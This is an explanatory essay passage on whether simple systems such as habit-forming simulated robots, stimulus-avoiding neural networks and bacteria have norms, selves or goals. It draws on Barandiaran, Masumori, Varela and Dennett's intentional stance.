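Barandiaran and colleagues do not limit norms to biological survival. A pattern of behaviour could have its own norm if it had to keep recurring to exist. Egbert and Barandiaran simulated a robot to show how this might work.

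Their controller treats the robot's sensor readings and motor speeds at each moment as a point in a space with one dimension for each sensor and motor. As the robot moves, the controller records parts of the point's path as "nodes". Each node stores the point's position and velocity, and a weight that determines the node's influence. When the robot returns to a similar state, nearby nodes change the motor speeds so that the point moves as it did before and is drawn back towards its old path. The robot therefore tends to repeat what it did last time.

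A node's weight $w$ changes over time according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -1 + \frac{20}{1 + e^{1000r^2}}$$

Here $r$ is the distance between the node and the current point, on a scale where every sensor and motor ranges from 0 to 1. When the point is exactly at the node, the weight rises by 9 per unit of time. The weight falls when the distance is more than about 0.054. A new node that the robot never revisits loses half its influence in about 440 time units, so a behaviour lasts only if it keeps bringing the robot back to nearly the same sensor and motor values.

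Egbert and Barandiaran used Braitenberg-style wiring to drive a robot towards or away from a light for 100 time units, then let the nodes take over. The robot continued to approach or avoid the light, as it had during training, for longer than unvisited nodes would have taken to fade. In another experiment, a robot that started with 5,000 random nodes and no training settled into five kinds of repeated path, all close to the light. Some robots that started with different random nodes developed habits that kept them away from it.

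No reward or target guides this controller. A habit succeeds if it continues and fails if it dies out, whether it involves approaching the light or avoiding it. In *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, Iizuka and Di Paolo similarly argue that a preference is a constraint on behaviour that behaviour itself shapes, and that it has no location in an agent's architecture.

Persistence may be too weak to count as a norm, though. Egbert and Barandiaran compare habits to trails in grass, which become easier to follow as more people use them, but a trail that grows over hasn't failed at anything. The case for a norm would be stronger if a habit adjusted to keep itself going when conditions changed, which they leave for future work. They also leave open whether one habit is enough for agency or whether an agent needs many that regulate one another.

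It is also unclear whether the norm belongs to the robot, because a habit can persist even if it harms whatever has it. Egbert and Barandiaran mention rats that need salt but take their familiar route to water instead of the route to saltier water. Such a habit would meet its own norm by persisting, but would fail the psychologists' tests of goal-directed action.

Stimulus-avoiding networks partly sustain their own behaviour. In the simulations of Masumori and colleagues, connections between excitatory neurons slowly decay. If the decay applies at every half-millisecond step, a connection that is not strengthened again loses half its weight in about 12 minutes. A successful escape strengthens the connection that produced it, but also removes the stimulus that triggers the response. A network that escaped permanently could therefore lose the habit. The wall-avoiding robot keeps practising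 only because its designers made it always drive forward, which takes it to another wall.

### Controllable inputs as "self"

Masumori and colleagues make the bolder claim that a network can regulate the boundary between self and non-self. They base this claim on autopoiesis, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's theory that living things continually produce their own parts and boundaries. In Varela's simple chemical model, a catalyst helps pairs of particles form boundary particles, which link up and enclose the catalyst. The boundary constantly decays, and new particles repair it.

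In the neural version, any stimulus that causes large changes in the network starts as non-self. If the network learns to stop the stimulus, the input no longer changes the network much and becomes part of the self. If the network can't stop it, input suppression reduces its effect, and it remains non-self.

The labels mark a real difference between input that the network's activity can change and input that it can't, but this doesn't match the usual meaning of "self". By this standard, a lamp you can switch off would be part of you, and your heartbeat, which you can't stop at will, would not. Masumori and colleagues also count a stimulus as self if the network can predict it, even if the network can't control it, so their account needs more than the distinction between controllable and uncontrollable input.

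The comparison with a living boundary fails because the neurons can exist without the boundary. In Varela's model, the boundary encloses the catalyst that makes more of it, but a neural network keeps running whether or not it separates its inputs. When strengthening and weakening were matched, the simulated networks strengthened connections from both controllable and uncontrollable inputs, so no boundary formed.

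The rewiring argument also applies to the distinction between self and non-self. The experimenters decide which input the network can control, and if they swapped a controllable input with an uncontrollable one, self and non-self should eventually swap.

### Does a goal have to be represented?

These arguments are based on features of a system that would make a goal its own. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, instead bases his argument on how well the intentional stance predicts behaviour. When we take this stance, we work out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. He argues that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

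He contrasts this with the physical stance, in which we use the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which we assume that something will work as designed. We take the design stance when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set, without knowing what is inside it.

The intentional stance can work for very simple things. Dennett applies it to clams, and describes an electrician who worked out how to protect a water pump by assuming that lightning "wants" to find the best path to ground. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter standard, under which talk of goals must reveal patterns that a chemical explanation would miss.

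Saying that one trained robot "wants less stimulation" adds little to a description of its reflex. The same claim is more useful for a family of networks with different wiring, because it predicts roughly what each one will learn, even though their connection weights might have no obvious pattern in common. On Dennett's view, then, rewiring can support attributing the goal of reducing stimulation to these networks, because that one goal predicts different behaviour in different arenas.

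Assuming a goal and applying the timing rule both predict when a network will succeed in reducing its stimulation, but the timing rule also predicts when it will fail. Describing these networks as having goals is therefore a convenient approximation, and the design stance is more accurate.

Dennett's approach conflicts with a stronger form of realism, which holds that having a belief is as much an internal fact as having a virus. If the same is true of goals, successful prediction is only evidence of a goal. On this view, a system with a goal must contain something that represents the outcome and guides its actions, like the set points in Keramati and Gutkin's model. The stimulus-avoiding networks have no known equivalent. Passing an outcome devaluation test would be good evidence that a network had one.

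| What the view requires | Simulated network | Culture that learns to stop a stimulus | Bacterium swimming towards food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk of goals predicts behaviour well | Yes, if its acts have immediate and lasting effects | Only roughly, because learning is unreliable | Yes |
| The system represents its goal | No | No evidence that it does | No, if it only responds to changes in concentration |
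| The three conditions for agency | No | Not as researchers usually keep it | Yes |

Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the bacterium cannot sense its own position, only how the concentration around it changes. They still count it as an agent because its swimming helps to keep it alive. A chess computer could be the opposite case. It may explicitly represent checkmate and choose its moves to achieve it, but winning does not help to maintain the computer. Those who think a goal must be represented would then say the computer has one, but Barandiaran and colleagues would not count it as an agent.
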